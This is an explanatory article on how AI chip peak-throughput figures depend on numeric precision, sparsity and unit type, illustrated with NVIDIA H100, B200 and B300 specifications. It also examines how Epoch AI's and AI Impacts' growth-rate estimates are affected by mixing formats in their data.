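# Measuring growth in computing hardware when chips move to lower-precision arithmetic

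## What a peak performance figure counts

Peak throughput is the largest number of arithmetic operations that a chip can perform in one second, according to its maker's specification. Makers of AI processors print it near the top of their data sheets, and researchers plot it against release dates to measure how fast computing hardware improves. It depends heavily on precision, the number of bits that the chip uses to store each number. Since about 2016, makers have added circuits for shorter and shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 4, and quoted speeds have risen with each step. Measuring how much faster chips have become therefore requires deciding which operations to count.

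The H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres that NVIDIA announced in 2022, has very different peak performance figures depending on what is counted. The table gives peak throughput for the SXM version, the fastest of several H100 products.

| Number format | Bits | Kind of unit | Peak, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | general-purpose | 34 |
| FP64 | 64 | matrix | 67 |
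| FP32 | 32 | general-purpose | 67 |
| TF32 | 19 | matrix | 495 |
| BF16 and FP16 | 16 | matrix | 989 |
| FP8 | 8 | matrix | 1,979 |
| INT8 | 8 | matrix | 1,979 |

The figures in the table come from NVIDIA's product page, which marks every row from TF32 downwards with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for the university's computing cluster, explains that the marked values assume sparsity, a way of skipping zeros, and are half as large without it. The table shows the halved values. The figures also depend on the version of the chip. The PCIe model has 114 working processor blocks, compared with 132 in the SXM model, and reaches 1,513 trillion operations per second in FP8.

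A newer chip may be slower in some number formats. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra of August 2025 at 2,500 trillion operations per second in 16-bit matrix work, two and a half times the H100's rate. Its listed INT8 rate is 160 trillion, about a twelfth of the H100's. Some measures put all formats on one scale, such as total processing performance, which US export rules use, and H100-equivalents, which analysts use, but these are also calculated from peak figures for individual formats.

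### Number formats

A bit is a single 0 or 1. A number format is a rule that assigns numbers to patterns of bits. A 32-bit format can represent up to about 4.3 billion different numbers, an 8-bit format up to 256, and a 4-bit format up to 16.

Integer formats assign them evenly. INT8 covers the whole numbers from −128 to 127, always one step apart. Floating-point formats (the "FP" in the table) work like scientific notation and divide the bits into three fields. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits set the power of two, and so the range of sizes the format can reach. The mantissa bits hold the digits, and so decide how finely the format can tell neighbouring numbers apart. For a mantissa field *m* of *M* bits and an exponent field *e*, the value is

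(−1)^sign × (1 + *m*/2^*M*) × 2^(*e* − *b*)

where *b* is a fixed offset that makes small exponents possible. An exponent field of zero follows a slightly different rule, which leaves out the leading 1 so that the format can represent zero.

NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* describes a 4-bit floating-point number with one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. With an exponent offset of 1, exponent fields of 1, 2 and 3 give the values 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and an exponent field of 0 gives 0 and 0.5. The format can hold only these eight values and their negatives. The gaps between values widen from 0.5 near zero to 2 between 4 and 6, which suits data whose values differ greatly in size.

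Larger formats differ mainly in how they split their bits between exponent and mantissa. FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, according to slides on the A100, the H100's predecessor, from Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputing centre (ALCF, 2021). BF16 keeps all 8 exponent bits but has only 7 mantissa bits, so it spans nearly the same range as FP32 with far fewer digits. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, which gives it more digits than BF16 but a smaller range, with a maximum of 65,504. TF32 combines the exponent of FP32 with the mantissa of FP16 and, despite its name, has only 19 bits, including the sign bit. NVIDIA (2022) introduced two FP8 layouts with the H100. One has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and the other has 5 and 2, which gives it more range but fewer digits.

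Eight magnitudes are too few for most data, so 4-bit formats store each block of numbers with a shared scale. The chip multiplies each 4-bit number *x*_q by the scale *s* to approximate the original value, *x* ≈ *x*_q × *s*. Suppose a block contains 9, 4.4 and 0.7. Dividing by a scale of 1.5 gives 6, 2.93 and 0.47, which round to 6, 3 and 0.5. Multiplying by 1.5 then gives 9, 4.5 and 0.75. If the scale had to be a power of two, the best choice for this block would be 2, and the results would be 8, 4 and 1.

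Two rival 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, differ in how they scale values. MXFP4 uses one power-of-two scale for every 32 values. NVFP4 uses an FP8 scale, which can take fractional values such as 1.5, for every 16, plus one FP32 scale for the whole array. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* compares the power-of-two scale to a coarse dial whose rounding error the 4-bit values have to absorb. NVFP4's 8-bit scale adds half a bit to each of the 16 values that share it, so a "4-bit" number occupies 4.5 bits, compared with 4.25 in MXFP4. The H100 has no 4-bit performance figure because NVIDIA introduced NVFP4 with Blackwell, the next generation.

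### From clock ticks to trillions

Most of the work in a neural network consists of one step repeated many times: multiply an input by a learned weight and add the result to a running total. Chips perform the step as a single instruction, the multiply-add. It contains one multiplication and one addition, so makers count it as two operations. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* sets out the calculation that follows:

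peak throughput = number of units × multiply-adds per unit per clock cycle × 2 × clock cycles per second

The guide uses the A100 as its example. This chip has 108 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks into which NVIDIA divides its processors, and runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second. Its dense FP16 peak is 312 trillion operations per second. Since each multiply-add counts as two operations, this implies that each block completes 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle (108 × 1,024 × 2 × 1.41 billion ≈ 312 trillion). In TF32 each block completes half as many, so the peak is 156 trillion.

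The same calculation gives the H100's peak figures, with each multiply-add counted as two operations. The chip has 132 blocks, and according to NVIDIA (2022) each has twice the matrix throughput of an A100 block per cycle, or 2,048 multiply-adds in 16-bit formats. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, this gives 989 trillion operations per second, the figure in the table. Each block also has 128 general-purpose FP32 cores, for a total of 16,896, and each core performs one multiply-add per cycle. At 1.98 billion cycles per second, these cores perform 67 trillion operations per second. Per cycle, a block therefore performs sixteen times as many multiply-adds in BF16 on its matrix units as in FP32 on its general-purpose cores, and only part of that difference is due to FP32 numbers being longer.

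The rest comes from the kind of unit that does the arithmetic. A general-purpose core can perform almost any operation on individual numbers. A matrix unit, which NVIDIA calls a tensor core, can only multiply small blocks of numbers, for example four by four, and add up the results. When a program adds two lists of numbers element by element, the general-purpose cores do the work, so the large figures in the table do not apply. In the preliminary H100 figures that NVIDIA published in 2022, FP16 runs at 120 trillion operations per second on general-purpose cores and 1,000 trillion on tensor cores, which is about eight times as fast with the same number of bits.

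The format label also refers only to the inputs of a matrix unit. According to NVIDIA's guide, tensor cores can take FP16 inputs and keep the running total in FP32, so an "FP16" operation may include a 32-bit addition.

The formula for peak performance doesn't depend on any real program, and real programs fall well short of the peak. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a study of 47 AI chips released since 2010, cites estimates that common supercomputing workloads use 5% to 20% of peak and that training runs for machine-learning models use 20% to 70%. Often the cause is that data arrives too slowly. NVIDIA's guide gives the example of the V100, an older chip with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and a memory that delivers about 900 billion bytes per second. To stay busy, the chip must perform about 139 operations on every byte it fetches. A typical network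 layer that processes 512 inputs together performs 315 operations per byte, which can keep the arithmetic units occupied. With one input, the same layer performs about one operation per byte, and the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Although peak throughput is only an upper limit, Epoch AI uses it because it gives a standard basis for comparing chips and makers publish it for nearly all of them.

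### Dense and sparse figures

A dense figure counts only the operations that the chip performs, while a sparse figure also counts operations that it skips. Multiplying by a zero weight adds nothing to the total, so the chip can leave that multiplication out. NVIDIA's version, structured sparsity, requires two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero. The hardware then skips half of the arithmetic and half of the memory fetches, as the slides from ALCF describe, and finishes up to twice as fast. Because the data sheet includes the skipped operations, the sparse figure is double the dense one.

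Trained networks do not normally have zeros in that pattern, so someone has to put them there. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) lists the drawbacks: the network tends to become less accurate, training takes extra effort, and the hardware and software have to be more complex. (TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second.) Qualcomm has an interest in this argument because it sells competing chips and usually quotes dense figures for them. The ALCF slides compare the language model BERT Large running with and without sparsity, so SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, is too sweeping when it asserts that no one uses the feature. But the comparison is a poor guide to the real gain because its two runs used different batch sizes, 49 inputs with sparsity and 256 without.

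A measurement of growth needs to use the same convention throughout. NVIDIA's 2022 description of the H100 listed both dense and sparse values. Its current product page lists only the sparse value for formats that support sparsity and only the dense value for the others, such as FP32. A reader who divides one row by another can mistakenly introduce a factor of two without noticing.

### Thirty times or fifty-nine times

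This may well have happened at Epoch AI. Its 2023 report puts the H100's INT8 rate at about 30 times its FP32 rate, but its later page listing Blackwell Ultra gives 59 times for the same chip and formats.

Epoch AI does not explain its figure of 59, but it appears to compare INT8 performance with sparsity to FP32 performance without it. NVIDIA's product page lists 3,958 trillion operations per second for INT8, with an asterisk, and 67 trillion for FP32, without one, a ratio of 59.1. The dense INT8 figure is half as large, 1,979 trillion, and gives 29.5, so 30 is the ratio to use. The table on Epoch AI's page supports this inference, since it lists the H100 at 2 × 10^15 operations per second in INT8 and 6.7 × 10^13 in FP32, a ratio of about 30. The PCIe version of the chip also reaches 59 only with the sparse figure.

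The factor of 30 reflects a change of unit as well as a change of precision. Moving from FP32 on general-purpose cores to TF32 on matrix units multiplies the H100's throughput by 7.4. Staying on matrix units and moving from TF32 to INT8 multiplies it by another 4, and only this second step is a change of format alone. The H100 is also an extreme case. Across the chips in the 2023 report, INT8 on matrix units was about 13 times as fast as FP32 on average.

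### Moore's law and rates of growth

People often judge such gains against Moore's law, but Moore's predictions were about how many components, chiefly transistors, would fit on a chip, not about speed. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he lowered the expected pace to a doubling every two years.

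People came to associate Moore's law with speed because, for several decades, smaller transistors also switched faster without using more power per unit of area. Transistor counts and clock speeds rose together, and in a popular version of the law, performance doubles every 18 months. Clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, but people still use the law as a yardstick for performance. NVIDIA advertises "performance gains beyond Moore's law" on its H100 page, and Epoch AI describes a doubling of FP32 throughput every 2.3 years as closely in line with the law.

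Throughput has grown faster than transistor counts. In Epoch AI's 2023 data on AI chips, FP32 throughput doubled every 2.3 years and transistor counts every 2.89 years, while clock speeds showed no significant change. Over ten years, those rates multiply throughput by about 20 and transistor counts by about 11. Both are below the factor of 32 implied by Moore's law, under which transistor counts double every two years.

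Some sources give growth as a percentage per year and others as a doubling time. For a quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year, the doubling time *T* in years is

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), and in reverse *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1

Epoch AI reports that the performance of machine-learning hardware in 16-bit operations has risen by 36% a year. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) by that of 1.36 (0.307) gives a doubling time of 2.25 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.3. The shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage gives 1.9 years, which is too low because the shortcut is accurate only for slow growth. Moore's two-year doubling time corresponds to growth of 41% a year, and the 2.89-year doubling time for transistors corresponds to 27%.

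A chart that starts with FP32 figures and ends with INT8 figures jumps by a factor of 30 from the change of format alone. That is 4.9 doublings, which would take about 11 years of hardware progress at one doubling every 2.3 years. Using the sparse figure at the end of the chart adds one more doubling, or another 2.3 years of apparent progress.

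## Why arithmetic with fewer bits runs faster

On the H100's matrix units, the peak rate doubles from TF32 to BF16 and doubles again from BF16 to FP8. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on the chip and each operation uses less energy. Halving the length of a multiplier's inputs shrinks the multiplier to about a quarter of its size. The rest of the chip shrinks less, which is the main reason published rates usually only double.

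### Multiplying in binary

A binary multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. To multiply 11 by 13, or 1011 by 1101 in binary, the circuit produces one row for each digit of 1101, starting from the right. The row is a copy of 1011 if the digit is 1, or zeros if it is 0, and each row sits one place further left than the row before. The four rows are worth 11, 0, 44 and 88, which add up to 143. Each row takes four one-bit multiplications, so the whole calculation takes 16.

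Multiplying two *n*-bit numbers produces *n* rows of *n* bits, or *n*² one-bit products, which the circuit must then add up. That makes 64 products for 8-bit numbers, 256 for 16-bit and 1,024 for 32-bit.

An adder is much simpler than a multiplier. It adds digit by digit, carrying a 1 where necessary, so its size grows in proportion to *n*. Patel's SemiAnalysis article *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles* (2024) describes an *n*-bit multiplier as essentially *n* copies of an *n*-bit adder, though real designs vary widely with their limits on area, power and clock speed. Storage and wiring also grow in proportion to *n*, because each bit needs its own memory cell and wire.

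The amount of circuitry needed for a multiply-add on *n*-bit numbers is therefore roughly *an*² + *bn*, where *a* and *b* depend on the design. For long numbers the first term dominates, so halving the bits saves nearly three quarters of the circuitry. For short numbers the second term matters more, and the saving falls towards a half. According to Patel, the adder takes up a growing share of the circuitry at 8 bits and below.

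### Why the mantissa matters most

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit multiplies their mantissas and adds their exponents. For example, 6 is 1.5 × 2² and 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹. The mantissas multiply to 2.25 and the exponents add up to 1, so the answer is 2.25 × 2, or 4.5. Only the mantissas go through a multiplier, so mantissa length largely determines the multiplier's size.

The multiplier also has to handle the leading 1 that floating-point formats don't store, so it works on 24 bits in FP32, 11 in FP16 and 8 in BF16. WikiChip, an online reference work on chips, squares these widths, which gives 576, 121 and 64 one-bit products. Although FP16 and BF16 both have half as many bits as FP32, FP16 needs 21% as many products and BF16 only 11%. Google Cloud gives this reduction as one of its reasons for choosing BF16 for its own AI processors, and says a BF16 multiplier is about half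 the size of an FP16 one.

Adding floating-point numbers takes more steps than adding integers. To add 6 and 0.75, the circuit first compares the exponents and finds that they differ by 3. It shifts the smaller number's mantissa three places to the right, from binary 1.1 to 0.0011, and adds it to the other mantissa, 1.1. The sum is 1.1011 × 2², or 6.75. The circuit may then have to shift the result so that it has a single 1 before the point, and round it to fit the format. In this example, each input's mantissa has one binary digit after the point and the sum's has four.

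These extra steps can add more circuit area than a simpler multiplication saves. Multiplying two FP8 numbers with 3 stored mantissa bits takes 16 one-bit products, compared with 64 for INT8. Yet Patel, citing a Qualcomm paper and others, says a complete FP8 multiply-add circuit takes up 40% to 50% more silicon area than an INT8 one. Most of the FP8 circuit's area is used to align and add numbers.

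### Measured costs

*High-Performance Hardware for Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial (Dally, 2015), quantifies these differences in a table of energy and area. Energy is in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule, and area is in square micrometres.

| Operation | Energy, pJ | Area, µm² |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer add | 0.03 | 36 |
| 16-bit integer add | 0.05 | 67 |
| 32-bit integer add | 0.1 | 137 |
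| FP16 add | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| FP32 add | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| 8-bit integer multiply | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiply | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| FP16 multiply | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| FP32 multiply | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | – |
| Read 32 bits from external memory | 640 | – |

Dividing the entries for long numbers by those for short ones shows how well the simple rules hold. The last column gives the ratios predicted by these rules, under which the entries for integer adders grow in proportion to the width of the numbers and those for multipliers grow with the square of the width. For floating-point multipliers, the width is that of the mantissa.

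| Change | Energy ratio | Area ratio | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer multiply, 32 to 8 bits | 15.5 | 12.4 | 16 |
| Floating-point multiply, 32 to 16 bits | 3.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Integer add, 32 to 8 bits | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Floating-point add, 32 to 16 bits | 2.3 | 3.1 | – |

The rules work fairly well for comparisons within floating-point or integer formats, but badly for comparisons between the two. Although an FP32 multiplier forms fewer one-bit products than a 32-bit integer multiplier (576 versus 1,024), its circuit is more than twice as large and uses more energy. According to Patel's article, floating-point multiplication can be more efficient than integer multiplication because the mantissa is shorter, but these figures show the opposite at 32 bits.

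Dally took the energy figures from Horowitz (2014), *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)*, a paper for a chip-design conference in February 2014. The areas come from circuits that design software generated for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker. NVIDIA's recent chips use a far finer TSMC process, so the absolute values no longer apply to them. The ratios should have changed less, since they depend mostly on how many logic gates each operation needs. But the table has no entries for BF16, FP8 or any 4-bit format, the formats behind much of the recent growth in peak figures.

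### Why the rate only doubles

Halving the bits cuts a multiplier to about a quarter of its size, but it allows less than four times as many operations per second from the same silicon. One reason is that the running total has to be much longer than the numbers being multiplied. In Patel's example, the language model GPT-3, a single output can be the sum of 12,288 products. Two INT8 numbers can have a product as large as 16,384, so the total can reach about 201 million and needs 29 bits, including the sign. With 4-bit integers, which run from −8 to 7, the largest product is 64 and the total needs 21 bits, only 28% fewer.

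Another reason floating-point totals need more bits is that a small product can be lost to rounding when it is added to a large total. Patel describes NVIDIA's method for training in FP8 as adding up the products in FP32, though he asserts that the hardware actually uses fewer bits.

Switching to FP16 saves less chip area if the running total stays in FP32. In Dally's table, an FP32 multiplier and an FP32 adder together take 11,884 µm². An FP16 multiplier and an FP16 adder take 3,000 µm², about a quarter as much. An FP16 multiplier with an FP32 adder takes 5,824 µm², about half as much as the FP32 pair. The effect is probably smaller in a modern matrix unit, which can add several products together before it updates the total.

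Wiring also limits the speedup. A multiplier for 8-bit numbers contains enough circuitry for four 4-bit multiplications, since 8 × 8 is four times 4 × 4. Four separate multiplications need eight 4-bit inputs, or 32 bits, but the wires into the 8-bit multiplier carry only 16. Unless the designer adds wires, only two of the four can run at once. Supplying more data also takes a lot of energy. In Dally's table, reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory takes more energy than multiplying two FP32 numbers, and reading them from external memory takes 173 times as much energy as the multiplication. Halving the bits in each number roughly halves the wiring, storage and energy needed to supply it, while the circuitry needed to multiply it falls to about a quarter.

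NVIDIA's figures for the B200, the first data-centre chip of the Blackwell generation, fit this explanation. The table compares the chip's rate in each format with the size of the multiplier that format needs.

| Format | Bits of storage per number | One-bit products per multiplication | B200 rate (TF32 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 32 | 121 | 1 |
| FP16 | 16 | 121 | 2 |
| BF16 | 16 | 64 | 2 |
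| INT8 | 8 | 64 | 4 |
| FP8 (3 mantissa bits) | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| FP4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

TF32 uses only 19 bits, but each number occupies a 32-bit slot in the chip's registers. It needs the same size of multiplier as FP16 but runs at half the rate. BF16 needs a multiplier about half the size of FP16's but runs no faster. In every row, the rate follows the storage size, not the size of the multiplier. FP6, a 6-bit format, is the exception. NVIDIA lists it at the same rate as FP8, so the two saved bits add nothing to peak throughput, which shows that the data paths have fixed widths.

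Formats also share circuits. A chip with a separate matrix unit for every format would leave most of its silicon idle at any moment, so designers reuse multipliers, adders and wires. As a result, few circuits are the ideal size for the format in use. The multiplier for one FP16 operation computes enough one-bit products for 30 FP4 operations, but the B200 performs only four FP4 operations for each FP16 operation.

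Four-bit formats also need scaling hardware. In NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers shares a scale, so when the chip multiplies two blocks together and sums the products, it has to apply both scales to the sum. Plain FP8 arithmetic doesn't need this step. NVIDIA does not publish detailed layouts of its matrix units, so outsiders can't say how much each of these limits contributes.

### Moving silicon between formats: B200 and B300

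Doubling the speed each time the number of bits halves is a convention that designers can break, as NVIDIA did with the B300 (Blackwell Ultra), the successor to the B200. According to NVIDIA, each chip has two large dies with 208 billion transistors in total, and TSMC makes both chips on its 4NP process. Any large difference in their arithmetic speed therefore comes mainly from design and power rather than finer manufacturing.

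NVIDIA sells both chips in racks of 72. The table below gives dense rates for a whole rack, taken from NVIDIA's specifications for the GB200 NVL72 and the GB300 NVL72. The specifications list sparse rates for FP8, INT8, BF16 and TF32, so the table shows half of each listed rate.

| Format | B200 rack | B300 rack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, quadrillion per second | 720 | 1,080 | × 1.5 |
| FP8 and FP6, quadrillion per second | 360 | 360 | none |
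| FP16 and BF16, quadrillion per second | 180 | 180 | none |
| TF32, quadrillion per second | 90 | 90 | none |
| INT8, quadrillion per second | 360 | 12 | ÷ 30 |
| FP64, trillion per second | 2,880 | 100 | ÷ 29 |

On the B300, going from FP8 to FP4 triples the dense rate instead of doubling it. INT8 ran as fast as FP8 on the B200, but on the B300 it runs at a thirtieth of the FP8 rate, which is why Epoch AI lists a very low INT8 figure for Blackwell Ultra.

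*Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025), a Tom's Hardware report from a chip conference, describes the FP4 gain as coming "at the cost of INT8 and FP64 performance". A rough count of circuitry supports this for FP64. An FP64 mantissa has 53 bits, counting the leading 1, so one multiplication takes 2,809 one-bit products, about as many as 700 FP4 multiplications. Each B300 performs about 39 trillion fewer FP64 operations per second than a B200 and 5,000 trillion more FP4 operations. By this count, the removed FP64 multipliers contained more than five times as much circuitry as the added FP4 multipliers. The count leaves out adders, wiring and circuits that formats share, and NVIDIA has not said how much chip area it reassigned.

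Some of the area may have gone to functions that the rates for these formats don't measure. Language models need to calculate many exponentials, and the B300 calculates 10.7 trillion per second, compared with 5 trillion for the B200. The B300's maximum power is also higher, at 1,400 watts compared with 1,200. Per watt of maximum power, its dense FP4 rate is 29% higher than the B200's and its FP8 rate is 14% lower.

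Published comparisons of the B200 and B300 often disagree. The table in the Tom's Hardware report lists a dense FP8 rate for the B200, 4.5 quadrillion operations per second, and a sparse rate for the B300, 10 quadrillion, which makes the B300 look more than twice as fast. The same table shows the B300's FP32 rate as less than a tenth of the B200's, whereas NVIDIA lists 600 trillion operations per second for eight chips of either kind.

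NVIDIA rates the same chip differently in different products, so its figures also need care. In the racks, a B200 reaches 10 quadrillion dense FP4 operations per second and a B300 reaches 15 quadrillion. On NVIDIA's eight-chip boards, the figures are 9 and 13.5 quadrillion per chip. The gain is 1.5 times in both products, but comparing a chip in one product with a chip in the other would give either 1.67 or 1.35. On the boards, INT8 speed also falls by a factor of 24 instead of 30, because NVIDIA rounds the B300 board's total to 3 quadrillion.

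When NVIDIA first announced the B300, its FP4 speed was available before its speeds in most other formats. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* estimated the missing figures by assuming that other formats would also speed up by 50%, and marked its estimates with question marks. It put dense INT8 at 7.5 quadrillion operations per second and FP64 at 68 trillion. NVIDIA's rack specification works out to 0.17 quadrillion and 1.4 trillion per chip, so both estimates were more than 40 times too high.

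NVIDIA chose which customers to serve when it cut INT8 and FP64 capacity on the B300, and it can revise that choice. Preliminary figures for the next generation, Rubin, show FP64 rising to 33 trillion operations per second per chip while INT8 stays at 250 trillion. The B300 is 50% faster than the B200 in dense FP4, no faster in sparse FP4, FP8 or BF16, and about 97% slower in INT8. A chart of dense FP4 alone would therefore show the gain but not the lost INT8 and FP64 capacity.

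## Growth measured at one fixed precision

The simplest way to keep changes of format out of a growth rate is to measure every chip in the same format. Epoch AI's table of chips lists NVIDIA's P100 of April 2016 at 11 trillion FP32 operations per second and the H100 of September 2022 at 67 trillion, both on general-purpose cores. That is growth of about 32% a year. Replacing the H100's FP32 rate with its BF16 rate on matrix units, 989 trillion, raises the growth rate to about 100% a year.

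### Fitting a line

Two chips make a poor trend, because either could be unusual for its year. Analysts therefore collect dozens of chips, plot the logarithm of each chip's throughput against its release date, and fit a straight line:

log *P* = *a* + *b* × *t*

Here *P* is peak throughput in the chosen format, *t* is the release date in years, *a* sets the height of the line and *b* its slope. Throughput that grows by the same percentage every year forms a straight line on such a chart. With natural logarithms, the annual growth rate is e^*b* − 1, so a slope of 0.30 means growth of 35% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years.

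The method assumes that growth was steady over the whole period. It counts each chip model once, no matter how many the maker sold. It also assumes that every value describes the same operation on the same kind of unit, which is hard to check.

Bootstrapping shows how much the slope depends on which chips are in the data. The analyst randomly draws as many chips as the list contains, allowing repeats, and refits the line. After doing this perhaps 1,000 times, the analyst takes the middle 90% of the results as a range for the growth rate. The range will be too narrow if many of the chips are near copies of one another. Epoch AI's table, for instance, has ten rows for versions of a single NVIDIA design, the V100.

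### Several formats with one growth rate

Many formats are too new to have a reliable trend of their own. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI had only eight chips with a figure for FP16 on matrix units, and gave no growth rate for them. A pooled model gets around this by fitting all the formats together:

log *P* = *a*(format) + *b* × *t*

Each format has its own level, *a*, but all formats share one slope, *b*, so they appear on the chart as parallel lines. The gap between two lines is the speed ratio between the two formats. A chip with figures in four formats supplies four points.

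The separate levels matter because the fast formats arrived late. Suppose a maker releases one chip a month for ten years and FP32 throughput grows by 30% a year. From the sixth year on, each chip also has a matrix unit that runs a second format eight times as fast. Throughput grows by 30% a year in both formats, but a single line fitted to all the points rises by about 51% a year.

The pooled model assumes that throughput grows at the same rate in every format, so that the speed ratios between formats never change. When that is false, the shared slope is a weighted average of the separate slopes:

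*b* = Σ *S*_f *b*_f / Σ *S*_f

The weight *S*_f is the sum of the squared differences, in years, between each chip's release date and the average date for that format. Formats with many chips spread over many years therefore get the most weight. In Epoch AI's table, that format is FP32, which has 124 values going back to 2008. Pooling FP32 with FP16, TF32 and 16-bit matrix figures gives growth of about 30% a year, close to the 28% for FP32 alone. The assumption that formats share a slope can be far from true. On the B300, the BF16 rate is unchanged but the INT8 rate is cut by a factor of 30.

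### Epoch AI's estimates

In 2022, Epoch AI merged two existing lists into a set of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that FP32 throughput doubled every 2.3 years. The 2023 study compared its 47 AI chips, which researchers had used in notable machine-learning experiments, with 1,948 other GPUs, most of them ordinary graphics cards. The table gives FP32 doubling times in years, with the middle 90% of 1,000 bootstrap results in brackets.

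| Measure | Machine-learning chips | Other GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 2.3 (2.1 to 2.6) | 2.3 |
| Throughput per dollar | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.9) | 2.5 |
| Throughput per watt | 3.0 (2.7 to 3.3) | 2.7 |

The machine-learning chips were faster than the typical GPU of their year, but the two groups improved at nearly the same pace. The difference in throughput per dollar could easily be due to chance, since Epoch AI had prices for only 33 of the 47 chips.

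The more recent figure of 36% a year in 16-bit operations comes from *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, which Rahman wrote for Epoch AI in 2024 using a larger database of more than 170 chips. When Epoch AI first announced that database, with a little over 100 chips, it estimated growth in raw operations per second at around 20% a year. A shift from 20% to 36% is large for a fixed-precision trend, and the contents of the 16-bit column partly explain why such estimates are unstable.

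### A 16-bit column with two kinds of unit

Epoch AI's guide to its database defines the FP16 column as performance on "non-tensor operations", meaning those run on general-purpose cores. A separate column gives 16-bit performance on matrix units. The H100 is listed at 130 trillion operations per second in the FP16 column and 990 trillion in the matrix column, while Blackwell Ultra is listed at 2,500 trillion in both. The FP16 column therefore shows a 19-fold gain between the two chips in three years, although the gain on matrix units was 2.5-fold.

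AMD's MI300X has the same problem. Epoch AI lists it at 1,300 trillion operations per second in FP16. A table from AMD (2024) gives the chip's "Matrix FP16" rate as 1,307 trillion, and AMD's online documentation uses the same label for the figure. The MI300X reaches only 163 trillion in FP32 on general-purpose units.

The mixture has a large effect on the slope. An ordinary least-squares line through the 84 values in the FP16 column rises by 36% a year. This matches the published rate, which was evidently calculated from these values. Eight of the 84 equal the matrix figure for the same chip. Another 21 are probably matrix figures too, judging by the chips' design: three more from AMD's MI300 series, NVIDIA's T4, and 17 Chinese accelerators from Huawei, Baidu, Cambricon and others. The table shows new fits to Epoch AI's data with and without these values.

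| Values in the fit | Number | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 column as it stands | 84 | 36% |
| FP16 without the eight identical values | 76 | 27% |
| FP16 without all 29 likely matrix values | 55 | 16% |
| 16-bit matrix column | 59 | 33% |
| FP32 column | 124 | 28% |

Ordinary scatter does not explain the drop, because the 95% ranges do not overlap. The range is about 26% to 47% a year for the first slope and about 10% to 22% for the third. Choosing which 21 further values to remove took judgement, and someone with every data sheet might choose slightly differently. But removing only the eight certain cases cuts the rate by a quarter.

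The 16% figure is not a good measure of progress either. On general-purpose cores, the ratio of FP16 speed to FP32 speed has gone up and down with NVIDIA's designs. It was 2 on the V100, 4 on the A100, 2 on the H100 and 1 on the RTX 4090, a consumer card from 2022. Once matrix units had taken over 16-bit work, NVIDIA had little reason to speed up FP16 anywhere else. The 16-bit matrix column is a better measure, and it shows growth of 33%. Epoch AI's published figure of 36% is therefore about right for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, although the data behind it are a mixture.

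### Three rates for the same GPUs

An older study from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found much larger differences between formats. Asya Bergal's *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) measured how fast the price of a given peak throughput, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), fell for FP32, FP16, and FP16 multiply-adds, the operation that matrix units perform.

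Bergal used both release prices, which makers suggested at launch, and active prices, which shops charged later. The active prices came from 38,138 price records for 352 GPUs on Passmark, a benchmarking website. Bergal dropped the cheapest 5% of these records in each short period, to exclude brief sales, and fitted a line through the lowest prices that remained.

| Operation | Fall in active price per year | Years to fall tenfold, active prices | Years to fall tenfold, release prices |
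|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 13% | 17 | 12.5 |
| FP16 | 21% | 10 | 8 |
| FP16 multiply-add | 40% | 4.5 | 4 |

The bootstrap ranges for active prices do not overlap. They run from 16.3 to 18.1 years for FP32, from 8.8 to 11 for FP16 and from 4 to 5.2 for FP16 multiply-adds. AI Impacts rounds the last estimate to 5 years in its summary. Converted to doubling times for throughput per dollar, the three summary figures are about 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 years. Epoch AI's 2022 study quotes them as 4.4, 3.0 and 1.8 years, and the first and third of these do not match the original page.

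Much of the fastest growth rate comes from a change in the type of circuit measured. The multiply-add series includes every GPU in the FP16 series, since ordinary FP16 circuits can do multiply-adds. From 2017 on, it also includes GPUs with matrix units, counted at their matrix rate. The precision stays at 16 bits throughout, but the trend line runs from ordinary circuits to matrix units within about five years, much like the line through Epoch AI's FP16 column. Some of the matrix-unit GPUs offered about three times as much performance per dollar as any earlier GPU in the series.

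Bergal recognized this difficulty and suggested that half precision might be "catching up" as chipmakers gave it more of the chip, without any deeper technical advance. The FP32 line also covers a longer period, 2011 to 2020, than the two FP16 lines, which cover only 2015 to 2020. That is short enough that one new circuit could dominate the trend.

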